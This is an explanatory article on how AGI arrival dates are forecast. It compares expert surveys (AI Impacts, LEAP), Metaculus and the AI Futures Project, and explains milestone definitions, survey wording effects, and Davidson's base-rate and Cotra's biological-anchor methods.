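# How AI progress is forecast, and why some researchers expect AGI earlier than the median expert

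## What an AGI forecast says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Forecasts of when it will arrive, often called timelines, differ by decades, even among people who follow the field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) put AGI at 2050. LEAP is a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. The two dates differ partly because the groups define what they are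 forecasting differently, and partly because they disagree.

AGI forecasts use a few technical terms. A *model* is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, billions in the leading systems. *Training* sets those numbers. The model makes a prediction about a piece of data, and software measures the error and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This is how language models first learn to predict the next fragment of text. *Reinforcement learning* usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task such as a math problem, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behavior more likely.

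*Compute* is the arithmetic needed to train or run a model, and a model's training compute is the number of operations used to train it. Running the finished model, called inference, also takes compute, so every use costs money. An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, observing the result of each step before choosing the next. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models with one another and over time.

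### The milestones

Shane Legg, chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, proposed the term "AGI" as the name of a field of study but did not define it. In the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he recalls that people who expect AGI in three years and people who expect it in twenty often mean different things by the term.

The forecasts discussed here involve seven milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) come from surveys of AI researchers by the organization AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the wording of both. LEAP has its own definition of AGI. The AI Futures Project tracks the Automated Coder (AC), which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines, along with the Superhuman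 AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Legg uses the term "minimal AGI".

| Milestone | Work it covers | Standard | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | Unaided machines do it better and more cheaply than human workers | Feasibility counts, adoption does not; jury service and the like are exempt |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply than human workers | Same as HLMI |
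| LEAP's AGI | Every primarily non-physical occupation | Beats the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of economically useful non-physical tasks | Commercially available; running it costs at most five times the equivalent human labor |
| AC | Coding at the leading AI company | The company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding | None |
| SAR | AI research | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | None |
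| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Better than top human experts | None |
| Minimal AGI | The cognitive things people can typically do | Typical human performance | A single gap disqualifies the system |

HLMI and FAOL should be nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues reason that once machines can do every task better than people, they can also take over every occupation, or are close to being able to. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, likewise describes occupations as "just bundles of tasks". Yet survey respondents place FAOL decades after HLMI. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that some people may picture physical work when they think of an occupation but not when they think of a task, or may consider whether employers would let machines do a job rather than whether machines could do it.

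LEAP's AGI is an easier target than HLMI in most respects. It doesn't require physical work, the AI may fall short on a tenth of the tasks, and it may cost several times as much as the person it outperforms. It is harder in one way, because a capability that a laboratory kept private would count toward HLMI but not toward LEAP's AGI. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's post gives a stricter definition, which requires a commercial system to exceed top human performance, rather than the 90th percentile, on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

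Under the AI Futures Project's definitions, any TED-AI is also a SAR, because AI research is a cognitive task, and any SAR is also an AC, because AI research includes writing code. The reverse does not follow. An Automated Coder could replace a company's programmers and still lack what the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls research taste, meaning skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. A SAR could be mediocre at law. The step from SAR to TED-AI is therefore a prediction that automated researchers would build the broader system. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, expects that to happen quickly. The AI Futures Project concedes that its model translates research ability into general ability only "very" roughly.

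The AI Futures Project has also changed its definition of SAR. In its *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to a 2025 scenario, a SAR was an AI that matched the best human AI researcher, worked faster and cost little enough for a company to run many of them at once. The current definition compares a company of AIs with a team of people, so SAR dates forecast in 2025 are not exactly comparable with those forecast in late 2026.

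Minimal AGI is hard to rank against these definitions because its bar is the typical person, well below LEAP's 90th-percentile professional, but it allows no weak spots. Legg proposes a two-stage test. The AI must first match typical human performance on every task in a large battery. A team of people then gets a month or more, with access to the system's internals, to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI cannot. If they find one, the AI fails. A system could meet LEAP's definition by outdoing most lawyers and accountants at nine tenths of their work, and still fail Legg's by misjudging which of two cars in a picture is bigger, a kind of error that Legg described as common in late 2025. Legg also defines a higher level, "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies.

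The 2027 date is a forecast for a machine that does AI research, while the 2050 date is for one that does nearly all office work. TED-AI is the fairer comparison to LEAP's AGI, and it requires more skill. Lifland and colleagues gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The choice of milestone therefore explains only a small part of the gap between the forecasts, and roughly two decades of it remain.

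### Reading a date

A full AGI forecast is a probability distribution that spreads 100% over the years ahead, with some left for the possibility that AGI never arrives. A single year is a poor summary of it. The example below is invented.

| Year of arrival | Chance in each year | Chance by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 8% | 12% |
| 2029 | 10% | 22% |
| 2030 | 8% | 30% |
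| 2031 | 6% | 36% |
| 2032 | 5% | 41% |
| 2033 | 4% | 45% |
| 2034 | 3% | 48% |
| 2035 | 2% | 50% |
| 2036–2045 | 1.5% | 65% |
| 2046–2070 | 1% | 90% |
| Later or never | – | 100% |

The most likely single year for AGI in this forecast (the mode) is 2029. The chance that AGI has arrived reaches 10% by 2028 (the 10th percentile), 50% by 2035 (the median) and 90% by 2070 (the 90th percentile). Someone with this view could truthfully say either that 2029 is the most likely year or that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. The first statement sounds far bolder, but under the same forecast there is a 78% chance that AGI comes after 2029 or not at all.

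The mode comes first because the distribution has a long tail on the right. AGI cannot arrive earlier than today, but it can be late by any amount. The AI Futures Project gave a further reason in reply to a reader, which is that growth in compute and in the number of human researchers slows the further ahead one looks. Progress that would take one year at the present pace might take several later on, which spreads the probability over more years.

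Real forecasts have this shape, and readers can easily mistake the most likely year for the median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Seven months later they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings" and explain that 2027 had been their most likely year, while their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland's forecast of December 2025, since superseded, had its median in mid-2032, its 10th percentile five years earlier, in mid-2027, and its 90th percentile more than fifty years later, in 2085.

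"Median" can also mean the middle answer in a group, with half the members above it and half below. LEAP's 2050 is a median in both senses because it is the middle expert's even-odds year. A group's median doesn't show how far apart its members' answers are.

LEAP first asked its panelists how likely it was that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. The 2050 date applies only if that happens. For someone who held exactly these median views, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be half of 80%, or 40%. The experts put 75% on 2065 or earlier, on the same condition, so this person's overall chance would not pass 50% until the later 2050s.

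The 2027 forecast depends on a different condition, that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project was inconsistent about this. Its supplementary materials implied an allowance for slowdowns, while some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made every forecast conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. This condition can move a forecast from below 50% to above it. If a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and sees a 25% chance of a slowdown big enough to rule that out, the unconditional forecast is 75% of 60%, or 45%.

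LEAP's question, as the Forecasting Research Institute describes it, includes no such assumption, so its panelists had to allow for regulation, war and anything else that might slow or stop progress. AI Impacts falls in between because it told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" when it asked about HLMI, but not when it asked about FAOL.

### Where the dates come from

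Forecasters arrive at their dates either by asking people or by extrapolating and modelling measured trends.

Forecasting by asking people requires a suitable group, a precisely worded question and a rule for combining the answers. In the AI Impacts survey, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The choice of group matters a good deal, and 80,000 Hours finds that every group has a serious weakness. Company leaders see the next generation of systems first but have reasons to hype them. Published researchers know the technology but have no particular skill at forecasting. Superforecasters, who are selected for their unusually accurate past forecasts, made those forecasts mostly about near-term world events and tend to know less about AI.

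Extrapolation needs a series of measurements, an assumption about how the series will continue, and a threshold at which the milestone counts as reached. The AI Futures Project gives a deliberately simple example. In late 2025, the leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. If the threshold is $100 trillion a year, roughly the size of the world economy, revenue would have to grow 5,000-fold, which at that rate would take about six years, until around the end of 2031. The project cautions that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually leveled off, and that nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AGI. The same doubts about the trend and the threshold apply to extrapolations of compute, benchmark scores or the length of tasks that AI can complete.

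A model also represents what drives the trend, such as the supply of chips, the number of researchers and the help that AI gives them, so the growth rate can change. This requires many more inputs, and only some of them have been measured. The AI Futures Project describes the rest of the inputs to its own model as "intuitive guesses", so the model relies on judgment much as a survey does. Forecasters can also use judgment to adjust the model's result. For the December 2025 forecast, Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030, and Lifland moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

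## Asking experts and forecasters for dates

The most widely quoted expert date for human-level AI, 2047, comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran in October 2023. AI Impacts is a research project led by Katja Grace, who asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The project ran the latest survey in December 2024 but didn't release the results until September 2026. It reports them in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought".

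Because of that delay, the 2023 figures stayed in use for a long time. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, still gave 2047 as the result of the most recent large survey, though the responses were by then more than two years old.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published AI research to take its surveys. In 2016 and 2022 it wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote individually to everyone whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to accept or refuse.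 AI Impacts paid respondents $50 and sent several reminders to people who did not reply.

The three earlier surveys gave these dates for HLMI (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) and FAOL (every occupation fully automatable):

| Survey | Researchers invited | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | about 2136 |
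| 2022 | about 4,270 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. *2022 AI expert survey results*, a preliminary report that put the 2022 figure at 2059 rather than 2060, described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016. The expected wait did fall from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years were the time that had passed between the surveys. The date then came forward by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were fourteen months apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between, and 80,000 Hours takes the shift as a sign that ChatGPT surprised AI researchers as much as everyone else.

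AI Impacts asks about timing in two ways and randomly assigns each respondent to one of them. Respondents who get the *fixed-probabilities* question estimate in how many years there will be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. Those who get the *fixed-years* question estimate how likely HLMI is by each of three given dates. Both methods produce three points on a graph of probability against time.

Turning thousands of these triples into one date takes two further steps, which Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes as matters of judgment. The first is to fit a smooth curve to each person's answers. AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise toward 100%, with two adjustable numbers that control the shape. Suppose a respondent gives the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the times t₁, t₂ and t₃. Software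 then looks for the curve F that makes this sum as small as possible:

(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²

AI Impacts then averages the fitted curves by taking the mean of all the respondents' probabilities for each future year. The headline date is the year in which that mean reaches 50%.

Both steps affect the result. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so the method treats someone who thinks HLMI might never arrive as someone who thinks it might arrive very late. Averaging can also produce a date that nobody believes in. If one respondent gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2050 and another gives it 5%, their average is 47.5%, so the combined curve passes 50% shortly after 2050, although neither respondent thinks the chance of HLMI by then is close to even.

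In the 2016 survey, the forecast for FAOL differed by 20 years depending on how analysts combined the same answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the averaged curve reached a 50% chance of FAOL after 120 years, while the median answer among individual respondents was 100 years.

### How the wording changes the answer

In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labor (FAOL), it was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The forecast dates are ten years apart at the 10% level and 69 years apart at the 50% level, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

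AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the people asked about tasks and those asked about occupations should have held similar views on average. The gap must come from the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, which may explain part of the gap, but hardly seven decades. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping certain jobs, such as priest, after machines could do all the work better. If so, they misread the question, which was about feasibility, not adoption. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, finds the gap hard to make sense of and calls the survey "full of contradictions".

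Other answers from the 2016 survey make the late FAOL dates even harder to explain. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that respondents gave a median 80% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within thirty years after HLMI. If FAOL came 75 years after HLMI, machines that already beat people at every task would still need several more decades to become able to do every job, even with much faster technological progress.

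Forecasts for the job of an AI researcher show a similar problem. The median respondent in 2023 gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do that job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. HLMI has to cover AI research, so it cannot arrive before AI can do that work. Yet the combined forecast put HLMI at 25% in the early 2030s and close to 50% by 2043. Some of the discrepancy may arise because an average can be well above a median when a minority gives very high probabilities. The rest seems to arise because people picture different things when they judge "every task" and "the job of an AI researcher", and don't check one answer against the other.

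Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for a year or a probability. When people in the 2016 survey were asked in how many years there would be a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 40 years. When the question was how likely HLMI was within 40 years, the median answer was 30%, whereas a group with a settled opinion would have answered 50%. People tended to give later forecasts when the question supplied the years, and the published HLMI dates combine both kinds of answer.

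The format of a probability question can have an even larger effect. AI Impacts describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) on the risk of human extinction. Some participants first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities nearly a million times lower than people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts notes that nobody seems to have replicated the result, and doubts that it would hold widely. The question was about extinction rather than dates, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about the exact size of a probability that someone has never had to state before.

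These effects imply that most respondents do not hold their dates firmly. Many probably have a general sense that human-level AI is some decades away, and turn it into a number when asked for one. A change of wording can move the result by more than the gap between 2027 and 2050. AI Impacts calls the forecasts "rough estimates" and adds that the respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be far wrong, although their average could still be accurate.

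Changes between surveys are more informative than any single date, because AI Impacts has kept the wording almost identical. If a question's wording makes answers twenty years too late, it should do so in every survey, and the difference between two surveys will still reflect a change of opinion. The 13-year shift toward earlier HLMI dates is therefore better evidence than the 2047 date itself. AI Impacts also widened the pool of respondents in 2023, which makes the comparison less reliable, but the FAOL date moved earlier too, by 48 years.

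Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the 2024 survey's median respondent did not expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Even at the time, the survey's answer fitted poorly with the previous year's forecast of HLMI by 2047, because a machine that can do every task can also do research mathematics.

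### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so researchers can tell whether forecasts shifted because people changed their minds or because different people replied. AI Impacts instead invites a new group for each survey. LEAP's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of experts and the general public, and the panel also includes superforecasters.

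The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, asked about AGI in Wave 8, between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Panelists first gave the probability that most LEAP members would agree before 2100 that AGI, as LEAP defines it, exists. They then gave the year they expected this agreement, assuming it happens.

The median expert answered 80% and gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also answered 80%, but their median year was 2047.

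Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% brings back the futures that the 2050 date leaves out, in which AGI does not arrive this century:

| By the end of | Chance of AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2057 or 2058 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. A conditional chance of 62.5% is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, so if the probability rises steadily between those years, it reaches that level in 2057 or 2058.

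This calculation is only an illustration, because it treats the two medians as one person's answers. Suppose three imaginary panelists put the chance of AGI this century at 100%, 80% and 30%, and the chance of AGI by 2050, if it arrives this century, at 50%, 20% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's two answers gives overall chances for 2050 of 50%, 16% and 27%, with a median of 27%. An exact figure for the real panel would require multiplying each member's answers in this way before taking the median.

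Panelists are also forecasting a vote, since AGI counts as having arrived once most of the panel agrees that it exists. The majority might take years to accept a system that already meets the definition, or might accept an impressive system that falls short of it. A panelist who expects slow recognition should give a later date than when they expect the technology itself.

An earlier LEAP question had a similar problem. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and *Introducing LEAP*, a post announcing the panel's first results, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one. A reader objected that the question had actually asked what panelists would say about progress in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute changed its wording of the result. A forecaster could be certain that progress will be moderate, expect 23% of the panel to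 call it rapid anyway, and answer 23%. The Wave 8 question partly avoids this problem by asking for the chance that a majority will agree. The answer is a real probability, but it is the probability of a vote rather than of the progress itself.

Wave 8 also asked about nearer-term progress, and the answers help explain why the experts' AGI date is so late. One question used the time-horizon benchmark of METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The benchmark measures how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that AI can complete. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The experts therefore expect about twenty years to pass between AI that can reliably do a day's programming and AI that can do nearly all office work. They can expect AI to be very good at software soon and still put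 AGI at 2050 if they think that the rest of the work is much harder to automate or that something else will slow progress down.

Many of the experts seem to think that AI would transform society before it reached AGI, the point at which it could do almost every office job. LEAP asked them to place AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and Level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Level 10 includes the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. The combined chance of Level 9 or 10 was therefore also 35%, higher than the rough 20% chance of AGI by 2039 in the table above.

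LEAP had asked the same question in its first wave, in the summer of 2025, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Individual answers moved in both directions, with 15% of participants moving up by more than one level and 11% moving down by more than one level. The other 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

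When panelists' probability distributions are pooled, the combined distribution can be wide because each person is unsure or because confident people disagree. LEAP's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the two contribute about equally to the spread in its forecasts. The interval from 2039 to 2065 therefore reflects substantial disagreement among panelists as well as each person's uncertainty.

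### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and build a public record of their accuracy. Nearly 2,000 people have forecast there when AGI will arrive. Each enters a probability distribution over dates, which they can revise at any time. The site averages the latest distribution from each person and gives more weight to recent ones, so a forecast that hasn't been updated since 2021 has little influence on today's figure.

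The question resolves when a single AI system meets four conditions. It must pass a long Turing test in which expert judges can use text, images and audio to try to tell it apart from a person. It must assemble a complicated model car from the instructions. It must score at least 75% in every subject of a broad knowledge exam and average 90% across the subjects. It must also solve 90% of a set of job-interview programming problems on the first attempt.

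80,000 Hours criticizes this definition as both too strict and too lax. Building the model car requires general robotic skill, which lags behind other abilities and isn't needed for office work or scientific research, so a system that could automate much of the economy's office work could still fail to qualify. But none of the conditions tests whether a system can pursue a long project by itself or produce a new scientific idea, so a system could meet all four and be unable to do most remote jobs.

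As of February 2026, the combined forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020 the median had been about fifty years away. Most of the drop had happened by early 2025, when the 25% and 50% dates were 2027 and 2031. Both dates then moved two years later over the next year, even though AI improved quickly. The robotics condition may be the reason, since better programming agents don't help a machine assemble a model car. Or forecasters may have shortened their timelines too much in the preceding years.

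Metaculus's median of 2033 is 17 years earlier than LEAP's 2050, and the difference in definitions doesn't obviously explain the gap. Metaculus's definition requires robotics, which LEAP's leaves out, but LEAP's requires professional-level work across every office occupation, which is a good deal harder than an exam and some interview questions. The forecasters also differ, and 80,000 Hours suspects that people who choose to forecast AGI on Metaculus are unusually interested in AI.

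A 2022 forecasting tournament gives some idea of how much the choice of forecasters can matter, because it used the same definition of AGI as Metaculus. The median estimate of its 33 superforecasters was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, while Metaculus now gives a 25% chance by 2029. The 19-year difference must come from the forecasters or from what happened in between, including the release of ChatGPT. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an excellent record and a strong interest in AI, gave AGI about a 28% chance by 2030. Samotsvety had brought its dates forward considerably since 2022, so news evidently accounts for part of its difference from the superforecasters. Its interest in AI may account for some of the rest, but this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

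### How much weight the answers can bear

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys often start with the response rate. Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, and the other 85% may have had different views. AI Impacts replies that this rate is normal for a survey of its size. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys, which suggests a rate of about 10% when more than 20,000 people are invited, and another large survey of AI researchers with a rate of only 4%. But a sample with a normal response rate can still be biased if the people who replied differ from those who did not.

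AI Impacts has better evidence against self-selection bias in its risk figures than in its dates. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit because the content annoyed them. Only 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or a similar catastrophe, the same as the whole group. This makes it unlikely that people already worried about AI produced the risk figures, but it does not directly show whether people who expect AGI soon were more eager to take part.

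AI Impacts found one response bias that affects dates. It looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied, and found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as invited researchers in general. Those from this group who responded expected HLMI earlier than other respondents did. Correcting for this bias would therefore make the forecast date somewhat earlier. Because the gap in response rates is modest, the correction would presumably be small compared with the effect of asking about occupations instead of tasks.

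The lack of time is a more serious weakness. The AI Impacts survey takes about fifteen minutes and covers the timing of many tasks as well as the risks and benefits of AI, so a respondent can spend perhaps a minute or two on the arrival of HLMI. That is not enough time to look at trends in computing power or consider what could go wrong, and barely enough to notice that two of one's own answers conflict. LEAP asks for more effort and collects written reasons, but its members are busy too. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, calls his forecasts there "rushed".

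Quick answers are still useful. A researcher with ten years in the field draws on that experience even when answering quickly, and the errors of thousands of people may partly cancel out. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If most respondents rely on the same habit of mind, such as a vague feeling that human-level AI is always a few decades off, a larger survey will give a more precise average with the same bias.

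An AI researcher can publish excellent work on one type of algorithm without following how fast the whole field is moving, and AI research gives people little practice in stating probabilities. Superforecasters have that practice, but mainly on near-term questions, which let them learn from their mistakes. A forecast for 2050 offers no such feedback, and 80,000 Hours doubts that skill at predicting near-term events carries over to an unprecedented technology.

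LEAP's two groups, experts and forecasters, give similar dates for AGI. Their medians are three years apart, and both put the chance of AGI this century at 80%. This suggests that neither kind of expertise makes a large difference to the dates. It is therefore harder to dismiss the 2050 date as the error of specialists who cannot forecast, or of forecasters who do not understand AI. However, both groups read the same news and see the same published results, so misleading public evidence would affect both.

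People inside the leading AI companies see more than that, and some of them hold different views. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. The participants disagreed about timelines, and the academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that AI could set off explosive growth by improving itself. The sample is too small to show much about how common each view is. But whether researchers believe in this kind of growth could change their forecasts by decades, and a survey of published authors combines both groups into a single median.

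## Estimates from base rates and from the computation required

A forecaster can also calculate a date instead of collecting opinions. Two kinds of calculation shaped much of the debate before 2025. One uses base rates, meaning how often comparable efforts have succeeded. The other estimates how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI and when somebody could afford it. The best-known example of each came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), probably held most of the money in AI safety.

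### Base rates

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what chance of AGI someone should give if they had been in isolation since AI research began in 1956. This person has since learned only how much effort researchers put in each year and that AGI does not exist yet.

The simplest answer uses Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. After n failures, the rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2). The 64 failed years up to 2020 give 1/66 a year, or about 20% by 2036. But the same rule implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is absurd for so ambitious a project. Davidson therefore replaced the 2 with a larger number, N, so that the chance on the first trial is 1/N:

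Chance on the next trial = 1/(N + n)

Chance over the next m trials = m/(N + n + m − 1)

The second formula follows from the first. The next trial fails with probability (N + n − 1)/(N + n), the one after that with probability (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. In the product of these fractions, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one success.

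Davidson's central value for N is 300. The 70 years from 1956 to 2026 passed without AGI, so the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1), or about 2.6%.

The answer depends mainly on N. At the outset of AI research, one would have given AGI about an even chance of being developed within N years of research. Davidson estimated N from the history of other ambitious projects. Eleven major successes of science and engineering took a median of 75 years, but this list leaves out failures, so Davidson gave AI research only a 25% chance of succeeding within a century. This gives an N of 300. Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1-in-170 chance of being solved in any given year, though Davidson considers them the least informative comparison. Davidson calls all these arguments "fairly weak" and accepts any N from 100 to 1,000.

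One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the method, called the method useless because AI research had no clear-cut "first trial" with a sensible probability of success. The objection is fair if 1/300 is meant to be the probability of success in 1956, but weaker if N only expresses how long a project of this kind might take, which is how Davidson chose it.

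Counting trials in calendar years also leaves out the field's growth. In a second version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of years researchers have worked on AI. Davidson set the odds so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same answer as before. AI research was growing by about 11% a year, so each calendar year counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years of trials. The 64 years of failure then count as about 159, and the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 count as about 40. The formula gives 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%, compared with 4% for calendar years. The estimate rises because the additional future trials raise it by more than the additional past failures lower it.

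A third version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run so far. The estimate rises to 15%, partly because this compute was growing even faster and partly because Davidson used a later starting point. He gave half the weight to versions that start counting failures only when training runs reached a scale comparable to the brain's computation, and those versions exclude most of the failures.

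| What counts as a trial | Low estimate of AGI by 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson then averaged the three versions, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. The central result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. For 2036, Davidson found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

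These figures leave out nearly everything people know about AI, so they are less pessimistic than they look. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is only weak evidence that it won't be built soon. To get a probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5%, a person would have to believe that AGI was likely to take hundreds or thousands of years from the start.

The method has become less reliable as a forecast because it doesn't account for how close AI is to AGI. In the calendar-year version, the annual chance of AGI fell from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370 over the six years since 2020, regardless of what AI systems learned to do in that time. Davidson had pointed out this weakness and thought it made the near-term estimates too high, since the AI of 2021 was so far from AGI. After five years of rapid progress, it makes them look too low. The compute figures are also out of date. Davidson's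 cautious scenario put the cost of the most expensive training run at $100 million by 2036, but a discussion of John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025) cites an estimate of $400 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in 2025.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, released a draft report in 2020 that became the standard reference for AI timelines. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) summarizes it step by step. Cotra forecast the arrival of a "transformative model", a single AI system that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies of it were run. Cotra pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, so the milestone is close to AGI.

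The first step is to estimate how much compute it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra took the computation that produced it as a guide. But it is unclear what should count as the brain's training, and Cotra used six answers, called biological anchors:

| Anchor | What it is based on | Median number of operations | Weight |
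|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A model with the brain's processing power; feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same power, but as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
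| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

The lifetime and evolution anchors are direct counts of operations. Davidson's report gives a rough figure of 10²⁴ operations for one lifetime, based on a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 10⁹ seconds. Cotra's median for this anchor is far higher because human technology is usually less efficient than its natural counterpart, and because a very low requirement would have meant that 2020 systems might already be transformative. For evolution, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm.

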